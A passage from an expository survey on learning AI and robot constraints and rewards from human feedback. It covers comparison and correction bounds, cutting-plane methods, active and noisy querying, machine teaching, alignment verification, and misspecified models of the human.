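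If we leave out logarithms and the length of the runs, the method needs at most the order of

$$\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{human comparisons}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{S^2A\,d+\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{pairs of runs}$$

to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. In the earlier method that Zhan and colleagues improve on, people had to judge every pair of runs. With ten features, four actions and 25 cells, the term $S^2Ad$ is 25,000. Doubling the number of cells raises it to 100,000 without adding any human comparisons. People supply information about the reward, and the machine can learn everything else unaided.

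The number of comparisons is independent of the environment only if a few features are enough to describe the reward. If every move in every cell can have its own reward, describing it takes $d=SA$ features, and doubling the number of cells quadruples the number of comparisons people must make.

The factor $\kappa$ is also a problem, because here $G$ is the largest total reward of a whole run. Raising $G$ from 1 to 6 increases $\kappa^2$ more than 6,000-fold. Zhan and colleagues therefore analyse comparisons between two single actions as well. The factor then depends on how much reward one wrong action can lose, which is usually much less. But the person has to judge each action by its long-term consequences, assuming the best possible actions follow, which may be harder.

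### Staying within the limit while learning

All these methods let the learner violate the constraint while it learns. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy the learner runs to satisfy the constraint, including those run only to gather feedback. People answer three yes-or-no questions: whether one run is more helpful than another, whether it is more harmless, and whether a single run satisfies the constraint. The learner must start from a policy known to be safe.

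For one constraint, let $m(\pi)=b-J_c(\pi)$ be the margin, the unused part of the budget. The method maximises

$$J_r(\pi)+\eta\log m(\pi)$$

The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, so it acts as a barrier. To improve the policy, the learner follows the slope of this expression,

$$\nabla J_r(\pi)+\eta\,\frac{\nabla m(\pi)}{m(\pi)}$$

and takes steps small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half at a time. With high probability, every policy stays within the limit. The guarantee applies to a policy's average, so a single response can still be harmful.

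The bound on the number of human answers is of the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}+d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$, ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is now the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. Each term is a product of three factors:

| | Measuring the margin | Finding the direction of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Updates of the policy | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Runs or pairs of runs per update | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $d^3\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
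| Answers per run or pair | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $d^2\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
| Total | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | $d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$ |

The barrier keeps the policy away from the limit, which reduces its reward. To keep that loss to about $\varepsilon$, $\eta$ must be about $\varepsilon$, and the policy may then come within about $\varepsilon$ of the limit. Because the learner divides by the margin $m$, an error $e$ in measuring it changes the slope by about $\eta e/m^2$, which is about $e/\varepsilon$ when $m$ is about $\varepsilon$. The slope must be accurate to about $\varepsilon$, so the margin must be accurate to about $\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the error can be at most about 0.01.

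Averaging to an accuracy of $\varepsilon^2$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ runs. Several people also have to judge each run, because the learner estimates the run's cost from the share of judges who call it safe. This conversion is nonlinear, so with $M$ judges the estimated cost is off by about $1/M$ on average. More runs would not remove this bias. Reducing it to $\varepsilon^2$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ judges per run.

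The learner finds out which way to change the policy by running slightly altered versions and having people compare them with the original. The alterations have to be tiny to stay within the limit, so the differences are tiny too. The learner has to magnify these differences, which also magnifies the noise in people's answers and produces the powers of $d$.

Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the first term by 256 and the second by 128, but it only quadruples Zhan and colleagues' bound. Chen and colleagues emphasise that the first term, which is the leading one, does not depend on $d$. But if we ignore constants, it is larger than the second only when $\varepsilon$ is below $d^{-5}$, which is about 0.00003 for eight parameters.

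The large number of runs comes mostly from the safety requirement. An earlier method with the same kind of barrier needed about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ runs when it could observe rewards and costs as numbers, and yes-or-no answers account for the remaining factor of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. These are upper bounds for particular methods, so safe learning may be possible with fewer runs.

Chen and colleagues used simulated judges to compare the new method with one that guarantees only that the constraints hold on average over training. In a problem with six states and three constraints, about two-thirds of the comparison method's policies violated at least one constraint. None of the new method's policies did, but its final reward was further from the best achievable.

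They also trained eight parameters of a three-billion-parameter language model. The new method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 with no estimated violation. The competing method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were over the limit. Its policies within the limit averaged 2.86, so a developer who cares only about the final model could choose one of those and do better than with the new method.

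With one constraint, the language-model experiment's settings allow about 157 million answers in a single training run. At 30 seconds each, people would need about 1.3 million hours to give them.

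## Corrections: cutting away constraints one push at a time

People give comparisons and labels after a run ends, but they push a robot while it is moving. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learn a constraint from the direction of such pushes and calculate in advance the maximum number needed.

### One round

The robots use model predictive control (MPC), which means that they plan a short stretch ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again. The constraint on a plan $\xi$ is a weighted sum of $r$ known features, plus one feature whose weight is fixed at 1 to settle the scale:

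$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le0$$

The person knows which plans are acceptable, and the robot has to find weights $\theta$ that agree. It starts with a box of possible weights, picks a guess from inside it, and chooses the plan that maximises

$$R(\xi)+\eta\ln m_\theta(\xi),\qquad m_\theta(\xi)=-g_\theta(\xi)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task and $m_\theta$ is the margin left before the limit. This is the same kind of barrier that Chen and colleagues use for safe exploration.

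Suppose a car earns one unit of reward for every kilometre per hour, and its passenger has an unwritten speed limit $\theta$ between 0 and 100. With $\eta=20$, the best speed for a limit of $\theta$ is $\theta-20$. The car first guesses that the limit is 50, the middle of the range, so it drives at 30. The passenger's limit is 35, so the passenger would prefer 15 and signals "slower". If the limit were above 50, 30 would have been too slow, so the car rules out everything above 50. It also assumes the passenger spoke up before the car broke the limit, which rules out everything up to 30. The next guess is 40, and another "slower" narrows the range to between 30 and 40. The third guess, 35, is correct.

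With more parameters, the robot reasons in the same way. Xie and colleagues assume that a push in direction $a$ would improve the plan as judged by the person's true weights. In symbols,

$$a^\top\nabla R(\xi)+\eta\,\frac{a^\top\nabla m_\theta(\xi)}{m_\theta(\xi)}\ge0$$

where the slopes show how the reward and the margin change with the robot's actions. Multiplying by the margin, which is positive, leaves an inequality that is linear in $\theta$. Its boundary is a flat surface that divides the space of weights in two, and the robot discards the side where the inequality fails. The assumption that the plan is still safe gives another linear inequality, which may remove more.

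The boundary of the cut always passes through the current guess. The robot's plan is optimal for that guess, so the slope at that plan is zero and the left-hand side is zero for every push. The robot can therefore control where the cut passes by choosing its guess, although the person's push determines the angle.

### How much a cut removes

A guess near the edge of the remaining region is risky because the push may remove very little of it. The centre of mass would be a good choice because, as Boyd notes in *Localization and Cutting-Plane Methods*, any cut through it leaves at most about 63% of the volume, however many parameters there are. But it is very hard to find when there are many parameters. Xie and colleagues instead use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. Finding that ellipsoid is a manageable optimisation problem.

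If we enlarge this ellipsoid $r$ times about its centre, it covers the whole region. The centre therefore can't be very close to one side of the region and far from the other, so a cut through the centre should remove a reasonable share. Xie and colleagues say this share is at least $1/r$, citing 1988 work by Sergei Tarasov and co-authors. Boyd gives the same figure without a proof.

The upper bound on the number of corrections follows in two steps. After $k$ cuts, the remaining volume is at most $(1-1/r)^k$ times the volume of the original box, $V_0$. If every weight vector within a distance $\rho$ of the true one would satisfy the person, and no push ever removes any of them, the region must always have room for a ball of radius $\rho$. With $\tau_r$ as the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions, the robot must find acceptable weights within

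$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\rho^r/V_0\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

corrections. For four parameters between −1 and 1 and $\rho=0.1$, the box has a volume of 16 and the ball about 0.0005. Each cut leaves at most three-quarters of the volume, so $K=37$. With eight parameters, the ball is a much smaller part of the box, and each cut removes only an eighth, so $K=169$.

However, the share of $1/r$ can't be right for two parameters, because it would mean that every cut removes at least half the area. Suppose the first push cuts a square along its diagonal and leaves a triangle. Zhou (2026), in *Sharp Volume Contraction of a Centrally Cut John Ellipsoid*, notes that the largest ellipse in a triangle has its centre at the triangle's centre of mass. A line through that point parallel to one side cuts off a smaller triangle with 4/9 of the area, so if the robot discards the smaller triangle,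 it removes less than half.

The argument works if we measure the volume of the largest ellipsoid instead of the volume of the region. Zhou, Zou and Liu (2026), in *A Spectral Proof of Khachiyan's Ellipsoid Conjecture*, proved that after any cut through the centre, the new largest ellipsoid has at most $\sqrt e/2$, or 82.4%, of the old one's volume. Zhou then found the exact worst case for each number of parameters. The ellipsoid loses half its width across the cut, and in each of the other $r-1$ directions it grows by a factor of $\sqrt{r/(r-1)}$, because it can spread into space that the old one didn't fill. Its volume therefore shrinks at least by the factor

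$$R_r=\frac12\left(\frac{r}{r-1}\right)^{(r-1)/2}$$

which is 0.71 for two parameters, 0.77 for four and 0.80 for eight. The largest ellipsoid in a box from −1 to 1 is a ball of radius 1, so the number of corrections is at most

$$k\le\frac{r\ln(1/\rho)}{\ln(1/R_r)}$$

The table compares this bound with the formula of Xie and colleagues for parameters between −1 and 1.

| Parameters | Xie and colleagues, $\rho=0.1$ | Ellipsoid bound, $\rho=0.1$ | Xie and colleagues, $\rho=0.01$ | Ellipsoid bound, $\rho=0.01$ |
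|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 14 | 26 |
| 4 | 37 | 35 | 69 | 70 |
| 8 | 169 | 81 | 307 | 163 |
| 20 | 1,240 | 223 | 2,138 | 447 |

With two parameters, the original formula gives a stronger bound than its proof supports. With many parameters, its bound is far too high, because it grows slightly faster than $r^2$ while the ellipsoid bound grows roughly in proportion to $r$.

Greater precision takes few extra corrections in both cases. Making the target ten times smaller only doubles the ellipsoid bound, whereas estimating a rate ten times as precisely from random labels takes 100 times as many labels. The difference comes from assuming that every push is correct, so the robot never needs to have a correction repeated to average out noise.

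### When no constraint in the box fits

Xie and colleagues prove that if the person's true weights lie outside the box the robot started with, the remaining region shrinks towards the edge of the box. The true weights agree with every push, and the set of weights that agrees with all the pushes is convex. If that set also contained a point well inside the box, it would contain everything between that point and a small ball around the true weights. Part of this would be inside the box and have some volume, but repeated cuts shrink the volume inside the box to zero.

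In practice, the robot can't wait for infinitely many corrections. After $K-1$ of them, it checks whether its latest guess is within a small distance of the edge of the box, and if so, it reports that the box is probably wrong. In a simulated test, the true weights were 0.6 and 1, but the box only went up to 0.8. The guesses moved towards the edge, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

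This certificate covers only one kind of error, where some weights explain every push but lie outside the box. If a passenger's limit depends on whether the road is wet and no feature records that, it may be that no weights explain every push, and then the theorem doesn't apply. The guesses could settle in the middle of the box with no sign of the error. A report can also be a false alarm, because correct weights just inside the edge look the same as weights outside it.

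*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a more general check. The robot estimates how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did. If even that hypothesis explains it poorly, the robot gives the input less weight. This check could reveal a missing feature, but it can't prove that one is missing because it gives only a degree of confidence.

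### Tests with simulated and real people

In the simplest simulation, the robot had to swing up a pendulum without breaking a limit on a combination of its angle and speed. With two unknown weights between −6 and 2 and a target radius of 0.02, all ten runs succeeded within 17 corrections. The original formula gives an upper bound of 16, but Xie and colleagues print 17.28, apparently because they left out a factor of π. The ellipsoid bound is 30. A simulated arm with five unknown weights took 25 to 30 corrections, compared with an ellipsoid bound of 54.

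Over 50 runs with the pendulum, the method needed 11.8 corrections on average. A method that also used the size of each push needed 240, because it treated the push as an exact measurement of the slope. Choosing each guess at random from the remaining region, instead of using its centre, took 11.9, so with two parameters the centre mainly provides a guarantee and makes the count less variable. The simulated people chose the direction of each push with the robot's own formula, including its value of $\eta$, so these tests didn't cover people who weigh speed against safety differently.

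Xie and colleagues then recruited 15 students who had not used the system before. The students played two computer games, using a keyboard to correct the robots. In one, they taught a drone to fly through a narrow gate, and in the other, they taught a robot arm to reach through a slot. Each student played each game ten times, and a trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the student gave up. The same students then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it, correcting the arm by pushing it by hand. Each student had five trials, with at most 15 corrections per trial.

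| Task | Trials | Success rate | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm and slot | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

The averages leave out failed trials, so a new user should expect to need somewhat more. The pouring test was also lenient. A trial counted as a success if the user was satisfied and more than 50 grams of water landed in the sink, regardless of how much landed elsewhere.

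Both games had 20 unknown weights, and the bounds for that many weights are in the hundreds of corrections. The players needed far fewer because they stopped when they liked what the robot did, which can happen long before the robot has identified the constraint. Even if every correction had removed half of the remaining space, 16 corrections would have narrowed the range of each weight by only about 43% on average.

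All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept approaching the gate's top edge, and the players corrected it there. The boundary it learned matched the top edge but was unrelated to the bottom one. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail on targets below the gate, and suggest training with more varied targets. Corrections, like demonstrations, reveal a limit only where the task brings the robot close to it.

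### Wrong pushes and late pushes

The guarantee requires pushes to point the right way on average, so an occasional wrong push would do no harm if the robot averaged several pushes before each cut. In the games, however, the robot made a cut as soon as it detected a push, so a single wrong push would permanently remove the true weights. If one push in 20 were wrong at random, only 44% of 16-push sequences would contain no mistakes.

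The players succeeded more often than that, so they either made fewer mistakes or found other weights that worked well enough. Still, Xie and colleagues identify wrong pushes as the main cause of failure. In one failed trial, a player pressed "up" by mistake at the start and could not get the drone back on course. Averaging would not have helped someone who made the same mistake every time.

One remedy is to cut less aggressively. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collect people's comparisons of runs in batches and use a vote within each batch to decide what to remove. The cut is conservative enough to tolerate some false answers. The method learns a reward from comparisons, not a constraint from pushes, so it isn't a direct fix, but the same idea could apply.

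Corrections also have to come before the robot crosses the limit. Suppose the passenger's limit had been 25 instead of 35. The car's first speed of 30 would already have broken it, and the passenger would still have signalled "slower". The car would have concluded that the limit was above 30 and ruled out the true limit, even though the push pointed the right way. Xie and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect early corrections, since correcting a car after a crash is useless. That is convincing for crashes, but less so for limits that people notice only once the robot has crossed them, such as how close it can come before they feel uncomfortable.

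The constraint must also be linear in features chosen beforehand, but it can still be curved because the features themselves can be. In the drone game, they were 20 smooth bumps spread across the area where the gate might be, and a weighted sum of bumps can trace many shapes. The designers did have to know roughly how far away the gate was in order to place the bumps. Adding features makes it more likely that some weights will fit, but it also requires more corrections.

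### Stops and physical corrections

An emergency stop and a push rule out different constraints. Suppose the robot on the grid is just left of the centre and about to drive straight on. If the owner pushes it upwards, the learner can infer that the centre or the cell beyond it is forbidden, which leaves about 3.1 million of the original 8.4 million combinations of forbidden cells. If the owner instead hits the stop button as the robot enters the centre, the learner can infer that the centre itself is forbidden, which leaves about 2.1 million. The stop is more informative here, but the robot has to drive onto the weak floor first.

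On a longer run, or with a limit on several features at once, a stop may show only that something has gone wrong, not which way the robot should have gone. The boundary it implies then need not pass through the current guess, so there is no guarantee on how much of the set of candidate constraints it removes. Xie and colleagues use stops only to reset the robot, not for learning.

One method learns from where people intervene, treating each intervention as a sign that the limit is near. With 15 interventions in the pendulum simulation, it recovered the wrong weights when people stepped in well before the limit, because their interventions marked the limit in the wrong place. The directional method worked at every distance tested, because an early push is still in the right direction.

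Stops also take up people's time. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the burden of human intervention as a major limitation, especially when the machine is somewhere remote or hazardous. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a way to reduce that burden by having a person block dangerous actions for a while and then having a model learn to block them. This works in simple cases but needs too much human time in complex ones.

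*Mo' States Mo' Problems* (2019) builds the stop button from demonstrations, ending a training run whenever the machine leaves the states that an expert usually visits. This can save training time, but it treats unfamiliar states as forbidden.

Earlier work on physical corrections mostly concerned goals. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) point out that robots usually treat a push as a disturbance and go back to what they were doing once the person lets go. Their robot treats the push as noisy evidence about the person's objective, and tries to avoid learning things the person didn't intend. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several pushes together, because one push may make sense only in light of another.

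Evidence of this kind makes some objectives less likely without ruling any out, so later pushes can outweigh a mistaken one. But when the robot also learns from the size of a push, a person who pushes too hard can make it overshoot. Jin, Murphey and colleagues avoided this in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) by using only the direction of each push. They introduced the cutting method for learning objectives, which Xie and colleagues later adapted to constraints. With this method, a push is acceptable if it is within 90 degrees of the direction of steepest improvement, as half of all possible directions are.

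## Choosing which questions to ask

The robots that learn from pushes choose each guess so that the next correction will rule out a good share of the remaining candidate constraints. A learner that collects labels can similarly choose which behaviour to ask about, which is called active learning. In passive learning, the learner uses whatever examples it is given.

Suppose a household robot plays alerts at a volume between 0 and 1, and its owner finds everything above some cutoff too loud, but the robot doesn't know the cutoff. After each alert, the owner says whether the volume was acceptable, and the robot sets its limit at the loudest volume accepted so far.

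If the robot picks $n$ volumes at random, its limit ends up more than $\varepsilon$ too low only when none of them falls in the stretch of length $\varepsilon$ just below the cutoff. The probability of that is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so it is at most $\delta$ once

$$n\ge\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac1\delta$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 300 labels. Most of them are redundant, because once the owner has accepted 0.4, a label for 0.2 adds no information.

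Bisection avoids the waste by halving the range that could contain the cutoff with each answer. The robot first asks about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer. After seven answers, the range is 1/128 wide, which is less than 0.01.

### When some answers are wrong

A single wrong answer discards the true cutoff, as a wrong push does. If one answer in five is wrong, all seven answers are right only 21% of the time. The robot could restore 95% reliability by asking each question 13 times and following the majority, but that takes 91 answers.

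A better method keeps a weight for every possible cutoff instead of discarding any. If the owner says 0.5 is too loud, the robot multiplies the weight of every cutoff below 0.5 by 0.8 and the weight of every other cutoff by 0.2. It then asks about the volume that divides the total weight in half, which is now 0.31. If the first answer was wrong, later answers move the weight back. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) proved in *Noisy searching* that a version of this method needs close to the fewest possible answers when there are many candidates.

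Information theory supplies that smallest number. Suppose the volume control has 100 steps. Identifying one of them takes $\log_2 100$, or 6.64, bits of information. An answer that is wrong with probability $p$ carries at most

$$1+p\log_2p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 0.278 for $p=0.2$. Dividing 6.64 by 0.278 gives about 24 answers. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares this kind of search to sending a message over a noisy line, where the hidden position is the message and each question is one use of the line.

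| Labels needed | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random volumes, all answers right | 30 | 300 | 2,996 |
| Bisection, all answers right | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Information-theoretic minimum, one answer in five wrong | 12 | 24 | 36 |

The figure of 24 doesn't include the extra answers needed to tell the right step from its two neighbours. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) adds a term for these, and with a 5% chance of failure the main terms of its lower bound come to about 30 answers.

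Assuming a constant error rate is also optimistic, because people are usually least reliable near the cutoff, where most bisection questions fall. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) covers the case where the chance of each answer changes with position. In the hardest version, every answer is only slightly better than a guess. If the owner were right 55% of the time, the calculation above would require about 920 answers. But if the owner hesitates because the volumes sound almost alike, choosing the wrong one does little harm.

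### When the saving disappears

Bisection requires the robot to try volumes that may be far too loud. That is acceptable for an alert, but a robot testing how close it can drive to a staircase can't risk going over the edge. Unless people can judge a description or a simulation instead, the robot has to approach the limit from the safe side, which can take 100 questions in steps of 0.01.

Even when every question is harmless, the number of labels a learner saves by choosing its questions depends on the shape of the constraint. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows this with points on a circle and a straight line that cuts off some of them. For example, a camera might be allowed to face in any direction except towards a neighbour's window. If the forbidden arc covers 1% of the circle, it could be in any of 100 non-overlapping positions, and each answer of "allowed"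 rules out only one of them. Finding the arc with 95% probability takes about 95 labels, whatever order the learner asks in. In general, the number of labels grows with $1/\varepsilon$, as in passive learning.

The hard part is finding the first forbidden direction. If the arc covers a share $p$ of the circle, a learner asking random questions needs $1/p$ labels on average to hit it, which is four labels for a quarter of the circle and 1,000 for a thousandth of it. Once the learner has one forbidden and one allowed direction, it can bisect between them to locate both edges to within a ten-thousandth of the circle, using at most 28 more labels.

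A learner that needs only $\varepsilon=0.01$ could skip the search for the smaller arc, because overlooking it would misclassify just 0.1% of directions. That may be reasonable for a mild preference, but it defeats the purpose of a hard constraint, especially if an agent pursuing its goal has a reason to end up in that arc. Certifying that violations are rare takes many questions because it requires the same kind of search.

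### Adding comparisons to labels

Comparisons can make the search much shorter. Suppose the owner can say which of two camera directions is closer to being forbidden. Comparing two opposite directions shows which half of the circle contains the centre of the forbidden arc, and each further comparison can halve the remaining range. After ten comparisons, the range is less than a thousandth of the circle. If the arc covers a thousandth of the circle, the midpoint of that range must lie inside the arc, and one label confirms that it is forbidden. The search takes 11 answers instead of about 1,000.

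Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, proved that labels and comparisons together restore the saving for any straight boundary in a plane. Let $f(x)$ be positive for allowed points and negative for forbidden ones, and let it change linearly across the plane. The learner picks 30 points at random, gets a label for each, and uses comparisons to find $q$, the allowed point closest to the boundary. If $p$ and $r$ are two other allowed points in the sample, then for any $\alpha,\beta\ge0$,

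$$f\big(q+\alpha(p-q)+\beta(r-q)\big)=f(q)+\alpha\big(f(p)-f(q)\big)+\beta\big(f(r)-f(q)\big)\ge f(q)>0$$

Every point in the wedge that opens from $q$ towards $p$ and $r$ is therefore allowed, so the learner doesn't need feedback on it. The same argument gives a wedge of forbidden points on the other side.

Each round takes at most 60 answers and has at least a 50% chance of settling at least half of the remaining points. Settling a million points therefore takes at most about 2,400 answers on average. With labels alone, the worst case requires a label for nearly every point.

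In three or more dimensions, the saving needs further conditions. Kane and colleagues construct sets of points for which many different boundaries put the points in the same order, so comparisons can't distinguish those boundaries. They prove that the number of answers again grows only with the logarithm of the number of points if each point can be described in few bits or if no point is too close to the boundary. The minimum distance to the boundary can be very small, because the number of answers depends only on its logarithm. The number of answers also grows with the number of dimensions.

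These results assume that every answer is correct. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) extends the approach to noisy answers and to typical rather than worst-case data. The person must also be able to judge how close different cases are to the limit. An owner who knows only that the centre of the floor is weak can't say which of two sound cells is closer to being forbidden.

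### A teacher who knows the answer

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* that a teacher who knows the cutoff can avoid the search by giving two examples, one just below the cutoff and one just above. If the owner says that 0.62 is acceptable and 0.63 is too loud, the robot can locate the cutoff to within 0.01. For greater precision, the two examples only need to be closer together.

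The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that rules out every answer but the right one. It is two for a typical cutoff on the 100-step volume control. For the camera, four examples are enough to mark both edges of the forbidden arc to any chosen precision, however small the arc is. But showing that no direction is forbidden requires ruling out every possible arc. If an arc could be as small as 1% of the circle, that takes about 100 examples, even for a teacher who already knows the answer.

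An owner who can name 0.62 and 0.63 could have told the robot the limit. Teaching by example is more useful when people recognise good examples but can't state the rule behind them. They may also not know which examples would help. Zhu, Singla and colleagues suggest that the machine could guide the teacher, for instance by requesting two very similar cases on opposite sides of the boundary. The teacher also has to know how the learner infers the rule from examples. If the learner shrinks its estimates towards zero, for example, accurate examples will produce an estimate that is too small.

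*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) gives an algorithm for choosing demonstrations that teach a goal. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, Ng and Russell's test turns the best policy into a list of inequalities that the weights must satisfy. The algorithm removes the redundant inequalities, finds which of the rest each possible demonstration would establish, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that establishes the most new ones. This greedy method is fast but may use more demonstrations than necessary.

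On random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, the algorithm chose an average of 17 single moves, although each grid has 81 cells. A learner trained on those moves picked a wrong action in 0.7% of cells. An older method stopped after five to eight moves, and learners trained on those moves picked a wrong action in 19% to 31% of cells.

Brown and Niekum also used the teacher as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. Learners that asked about the states where the expert's action was most uncertain ended up no better than learners that asked at random, but those that asked about the states where their current policy risked the largest loss did almost as well as the teacher.

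A learner that knows it is being taught can infer even more, because it can also consider what the teacher chose not to show. The owner's single detour around the centre of the grid was consistent with 131,072 constraints, and nothing in the run itself favoured the one that forbids only the centre. If the owner was trying to teach the whole constraint in as few runs as possible, the learner has a reason to favour that one, because an owner who also wanted to forbid part of the top row would have shown another run. This inference is dangerous if the owner was only delivering a parcel, because there may be other forbidden squares that the owner had no reason to reveal.

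### Testing a robot instead of teaching it

Checking whether a robot has already learned the right reward can take fewer questions than teaching it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare such a check to a driving test. In one example, a robot on a small simulated island, laid out as a grid, should reach its goal quickly without entering the water. Two comparisons are enough to test this. The robot must prefer reaching the goal to crossing more land, and prefer land to water. Any robot that answers both correctly will take an optimal route from every cell, as long as it acts rationally on a reward that depends only on whether a cell is goal, land or water.

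The reduction is larger across many environments. Amin and Singh's method would need about 17 specially built environments to learn a reward over 25 states. Brown and colleagues prove that two are enough to test whether a robot's reward is close enough to the right one, even if the robot will later act in environments with different transitions. The tester must be able to design both environments and see the robot's entire policy in each.

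Someone has to know the right answers before writing the test. In a driving simulation, one six-question test classified every candidate reward correctly, but its questions came from 100 comparisons that a simulated person had already answered. A pilot test built from real people's answers was 72% accurate.

The guarantee also requires the robot's answers to match its behaviour. If the tester can only watch the robot's actions, exact verification is impossible, because a robot that acts correctly in a state once may act differently the next time.

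### Requesting informative demonstrations

A learner that doesn't know the constraint can also choose which demonstrations to request. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025) picks where each demonstration starts and ends so that the path touches a part of the constraint's boundary that is still uncertain.

The method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the constraint at every point and how uncertain each estimate is. It then draws several plausible constraints from the model and finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each. For each point, it picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them is likely to touch the boundary there. The demonstrator supplies the path, and the learner updates the model.

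In simulations, this was more accurate than choosing starts and goals at random:

| Simulated machine | Unknown obstacle | Points misclassified, random requests | Points misclassified, chosen requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | First | 2.12% | 0.04% |
| Wheeled robot | Second | 0.88% | 0% |
| Wheeled robot | Third | 5.08% | 0.44% |
| Quadcopter | Hourglass | 5.77% | 0.81% |

Most of the improvement came near the edges of the obstacles. The experiments compared accuracy round by round, so they show fewer errors for a similar amount of data, but not how many demonstrations were saved.

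The simulated demonstrations also came from an optimiser. A person might have to refuse some requests, because the method accepted starts and goals with as little as an estimated 55% chance of being safe, and in some cases 30%.

### Preference questions for language models

Choosing which questions to ask has had mixed results for language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four models with up to seven billion parameters. During training, each model wrote several responses to every prompt, and a judge compared selected pairs. One method chose pairs at random. The other chose prompts where the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in quality.

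The second version did not consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained model, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. But it sometimes prevented training from damaging a weaker model's general abilities. In one setting, a two-billion-parameter model trained on random pairs lost about ten percentage points on standard tests, though the results varied widely between runs. The same model lost nothing when trained on chosen pairs.

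*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had more success. It also selects pairs that may differ greatly in quality, but it draws them from the responses of 30 models. The resulting datasets matched or beat those built with fixed selection rules, with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. The wider range of responses may explain part of the difference, since careful selection can achieve little when one model's responses to a prompt are all very similar.

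The best question to ask depends on how the answer will be used. A large gap in quality can make a pair useful for training a model, but under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing such a pair is a poor way to measure the gap. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the usual criteria for designing experiments don't fit preference questions well, and give a method whose guaranteed number of labels depends on how hard the particular problem is.

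Oh et al. and Melikidze et al. both used language models as judges, so neither experiment measured how many human answers the selection would save. Both also dealt mainly with general quality rather than with finding a rare forbidden response, where random questions are most wasteful.

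## When the assumed model of the human is wrong

Every method described so far assumes something about how people produce their feedback. The learner may assume that the owner steers perfectly, makes mistakes in the way the softmax describes, or saw the whole run before labelling it. If the assumption is wrong, the errors go in the same direction each time, so collecting more feedback doesn't average them out.

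### Values and the way people act on them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer if it assumes nothing about how rational a person is. They describe the person as a pair: a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The learner observes only the result,

$$p(R)=\pi$$

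They also suppose that the learner already knows $\pi$ exactly, so a shortage of data can't be the problem.

Take two of the owner's decisions on the grid. In the cell to the left of the centre, the owner steers up instead of right, and in the cell above that one, right instead of down. The natural explanation is that the owner wants a short route, must keep off the centre and plans sensibly. But the same recipe yields three other explanations for these decisions, or for any policy:

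| Explanation | Rewards | How the owner chooses | What a robot maximising these rewards would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the owner did, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest reward | Copy the owner |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever the owner did, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest reward | Avoid everything the owner did |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Makes these moves regardless of reward | Anything at all |

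Every possible reward has some planner that fits the demonstration. With two options in each of the two cells, there are four possible policies. If the learner considers all planners equally likely, each reward had a one in four chance of producing what the owner did, so the learner can infer nothing about the reward from the demonstration. Knowing the reward doesn't help the learner find the constraint either, because if the owner breaks rules on purpose, the forbidden cells could be the seven on the owner's route.

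Watching the owner in a second environment could separate the presence reward from the arrival reward, but it can't settle this question, because we could explain whatever the owner does there in the same way.

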